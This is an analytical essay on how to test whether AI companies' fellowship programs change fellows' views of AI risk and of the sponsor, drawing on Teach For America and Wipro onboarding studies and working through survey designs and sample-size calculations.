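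Teach for America seems to have affected careers too. *The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes* (Dobbie and Fryer, 2015), an earlier study that used the same cutoff, found that participants became more racially tolerant, more optimistic about poor children's prospects and more likely to work in education. As alumni gained influence, critics began to worry that the organization stood for one particular view of how to improve schools. People who worry about AI companies' fellowships have much the same concern. *How Teach for America Affects Beliefs About Education* (Conn, Lovison and Mo, 2022) examined the concern about Teach for America by comparing the education policy views of finalists near the cutoff.

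### Which part of the program changed people

Teach For America trains its teachers intensively the summer before they start, so they might have picked up their new beliefs from the organization rather than from their work in schools. Mo and Conn checked this in the 2015 cohort, who had completed the training but had taught for less than three months. None of the 26 differences they measured in this group was statistically significant, and 24 were smaller than the corresponding later effect or went in the opposite direction. They found this somewhat reassuring, but the group was too small to rule out an early effect.

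Differences between regions also suggest that the teachers changed because of the students they met. In regions where more than half the students were black, taking part raised the share of people who felt particularly close to black Americans by 19.1 percentage points, compared with an estimated 1.3 points elsewhere. This comparison is less secure than the main one because Teach For America took participants' regional preferences into account when placing them.

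A four-month AI fellowship ends at roughly the stage where the 2015 cohort showed no clear change. That is a reason to expect small effects, but other differences between the two experiences could matter more than their length. Fellows work with mentors who may have a lot of influence over their next job, unlike the children a new teacher spends the day with. Fellows have often thought about AI risk for years, so four months may not change their estimate of the danger much. But their opinion of a particular company may rest on a few news stories and change quickly once they meet the staff.

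Age is another difference, since most Teach For America applicants were under 25. The results for older applicants followed a similar pattern but were much less precise, and we can infer little from them about a professor who spends six weeks at Anthropic. The method does apply to AI developers' programs, as does the finding that a program can lastingly change the beliefs of people who volunteered because they already cared about its cause.

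### One hour of onboarding at a call center

The cutoff method measures the effect of a whole program. To find out whether one part matters, a company has to vary that part and keep the rest the same. Cable, Gino and Staats (2013), in *Breaking Them In or Eliciting Their Best?*, did this at Wipro, an Indian company whose call centers started new agents in batches of 15 to 25.

Some batches of new agents at Wipro spent an extra hour on their first day focusing on themselves. A senior leader talked about how working at Wipro would let them express themselves. The agents then wrote about which of their unique qualities led to their best work, used this to introduce themselves to the group, and got sweatshirts with their own names. Other batches spent the hour on the company. They heard from a senior leader and a star employee why Wipro was outstanding, wrote about what made them proud to join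 it, and got sweatshirts with the company's name. A control group had only the usual training.

By the end of May 2011, about seven months after the experiment began, 55% of the 605 agents had left. Turnover was 26.7% higher among agents whose extra hour was about Wipro than among those whose hour was about themselves, and 47.2% higher in the control group, which had the usual training. These figures imply that about 40% of the agents who had talked about themselves left, compared with 51% of those who had heard about Wipro and 59% of the control group. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant.

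The experiment was weaker than one that assigned each person at random. Cable and colleagues wrote that they assigned whole batches to the different versions, but did not say this was random. Only 96 agents had the session about themselves and 101 had the session about the company, probably four to seven batches each, so one unusually good trainer could have made a noticeable difference. The groups also served different mixes of Wipro's customers, although the results held up when the analysis allowed for this.

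Cable and colleagues reported similar results from a laboratory experiment with 175 students, who could choose whether to return for a second day of paid work. About 74% returned after an introduction focused on themselves, compared with 54% after one focused on the research team and 55% in the control group. This result deserves less weight because Francesca Gino led the laboratory work, and both Daniel Cable and Bradley Staats said they had never had the raw data from it. They said this on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors record who collected and held the data for their joint papers. Cable also said that they did have the Wipro data, which Staats had collected, and that they had replicated those results.

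Neither experiment measured whether newcomers came to share the organization's opinions. The Wipro result is still relevant because it concerns who stayed, and onboarding can change the mix of opinions on a company's staff by affecting who joins or stays, even if it persuades nobody. Suppose a warmer welcome led four more of the doubtful fellows in the imaginary cohort of 40 to take jobs, without changing anyone's opinion of the company. The favorable share of those hired would fall from 79% to 61% (11 of 18).

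The session about newcomers' own strengths was a clear case of investiture, and Van Maanen and Schein's prediction about investiture conflicts with Jones's. The Wipro experiment cannot settle the dispute because Cable and colleagues did not measure how ready the agents were to change their role, though they acknowledged that measuring it would have been useful.

### What surveys of newcomers add

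Most research on socialization tactics relies on newcomers' own reports of their employer's treatment and their response to it. Jones's 1986 survey of business school graduates found, as he had predicted, that institutionalized tactics went with a more custodial orientation. Ashforth and Saks later found much the same. A recent meta-analysis found correlations of 0.24 to 0.40 between institutionalized tactics and newcomers' adjustment, meaning how far they felt accepted, understood their role, mastered their tasks and thought they fitted in. Even a correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16% of the variation between people. The links were generally strongest for the serial and investiture tactics, at 0.29 to 0.47, and weakest for starting in a group with formal training, at 0.10 to 0.30. If programs at AI developers are similar, a good mentor probably matters more than a shared first week.

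The direction of cause in these correlations is uncertain because newcomers who are already getting on well may remember the onboarding as better organized. Only 4% of the studies were of interns, probably the closest group to fellows. Newcomers can also fit in without agreeing with their employer.

Field experiments provide better evidence about retention. A second meta-analysis, of 83 such experiments in workplaces, universities and the armed forces, found that socialization programs multiplied the odds of staying by 1.46 on average. If an AI company would otherwise keep 35% of its fellows, an effect of that size would raise the figure to about 44%. The program could do this by changing fellows' minds, or by making the job more pleasant without changing their minds.

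### A test for AI programs

An AI company could find out whether its program changes beliefs without altering the program. Outside researchers would ask every finalist the same questions before the admission decision, at the end of the program and a year later. Rejected finalists would answer on the same dates as the fellows.

The company should never see individual answers. An applicant who thinks Anthropic will read the form has a reason to sound enthusiastic about working there, and so does a fellow waiting for an offer. A university team could hold the answers and publish only group results.

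The questions need to separate opinions about AI from opinions about the company. For example, finalists could estimate the chance that AI causes a catastrophe within 20 years, and say how confident they are that the company would delay a model that failed a safety test. They could also say whether they would take a job there, and what they would do if a manager asked them to tone down a worrying result.

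People may not notice that they have become more lenient toward their sponsor, so the researchers should test their judgment as well. They could give each person a short safety report with several deliberate flaws, and randomly vary whether it carries the sponsor's name or a competitor's. If fellows find fewer flaws in the sponsor's version by the end of the program, and rejected finalists show no such change, the fellows have probably lost some independence.

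To make the comparison at the cutoff, the company would have to score every finalist and mostly follow the scores when making offers. Anthropic already uses technical assessments and interviews, which could supply a score. But if mentors choose individual fellows, there may be no single cutoff, and the company would have to create one.

The answers from before the decision matter because rejection can change opinions too. Suppose finalists on both sides of the cutoff initially rate the company 5 out of 7. Four months later, the fellows still give it 5 and the rejected finalists give it 4. Researchers who had only the later answers could mistake the difference for the program's effect on the fellows, but the earlier answers show that only the rejected group changed. This was less of a problem for Mo and Conn because they asked about American society, not Teach For America.

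Some rejected finalists will join MATS or another company's fellowship. The test would then partly compare one program with another, and could miss an effect that both have. Mo and Conn faced a milder version of this problem, because over a third of the people who did not take part went to work in education anyway. Their estimates barely changed when they compared participants only with people who had worked in education, law or nonprofits.

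The follow-up a year later would show whether a change outlasts the fellowship. If former fellows become much more critical once they have jobs elsewhere, some of their earlier approval may have been caution. The researchers should still compare everyone admitted with everyone rejected near the cutoff. If they looked only at fellows the company had hired, they would bring back the selection effect the test is supposed to remove.

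### How many people the test needs

The calculation is simplest when a lottery splits people into two equal groups. Suppose the researchers want to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). If the standard deviation is 1.5 points on a seven-point scale, that difference is 0.45 points.

They also have to decide how much risk of error to accept. With 80% power, the study will detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. With a two-sided 5% significance level, it will report a difference in either direction one time in 20 when there is none. These choices correspond to the values 0.84 and 1.96 in the standard formula:

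n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 174.2

Each group therefore needs about 175 people, or 350 in all. Using the answers from before the decision can reduce this number, because they account for much of the variation between people. If the earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7, about 89 people per group are enough.

A cutoff design needs many more people. The researchers have to estimate opinions exactly at the cutoff, which is the edge of each group, by fitting a line through the answers of people with nearby scores. If those scores are evenly spread, an estimate at the edge has four times the variance of a simple average, so the study needs about 700 people on each side, all near the cutoff.

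The required sample grows further if the company makes exceptions to the cutoff or people decline offers. At Teach For America, scoring just above the cutoff rather than just below it raised participation by only about 25 percentage points. At that rate, the difference in outcomes between the two groups is a quarter of the program's effect, and detecting it takes about 16 times as many people.

| Design | People needed in each group |
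|---|---|
| Lottery, questions only at the end | About 175 |
| Lottery, questions before and after | About 89 |
| Strict cutoff, questions only at the end | About 700 |
| Cutoff as loose as Teach For America's, questions only at the end | About 11,000 |

The AI programs are much smaller. OpenAI takes slightly more than 30 residents a year, so it would need nearly six years to fill one group of 175. If Anthropic chose fellows from its finalists by lottery, a study comparing 45 fellows, about an average cohort, with 45 rejected finalists could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.6 standard deviations, twice the target. A program could therefore have a moderate effect even if a company surveyed one cohort this way and found no significant difference.

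The cutoff comparison would take even longer. If 15 fellows in each cohort scored close to a strict cutoff, the researchers would need 47 cohorts to reach 700 fellows. Surveying them beforehand might reduce that to 24 cohorts, or eight years at three cohorts a year. The comparison is easy to add to an existing program, but it would probably take too long to be useful unless several companies pooled their results.

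A lottery among borderline finalists would be much faster. Anthropic could admit its clear favorites as usual, then pick 30 finalists it finds hard to rank and draw lots for the last 15 places. If it surveyed all 30 before and after the program, it would have enough people to estimate the program's effect after six cohorts, or about two years. If only 60% of them answered the final survey, it would need ten cohorts, and the result could still be misleading if finalists who lost the draw were less likely to reply.
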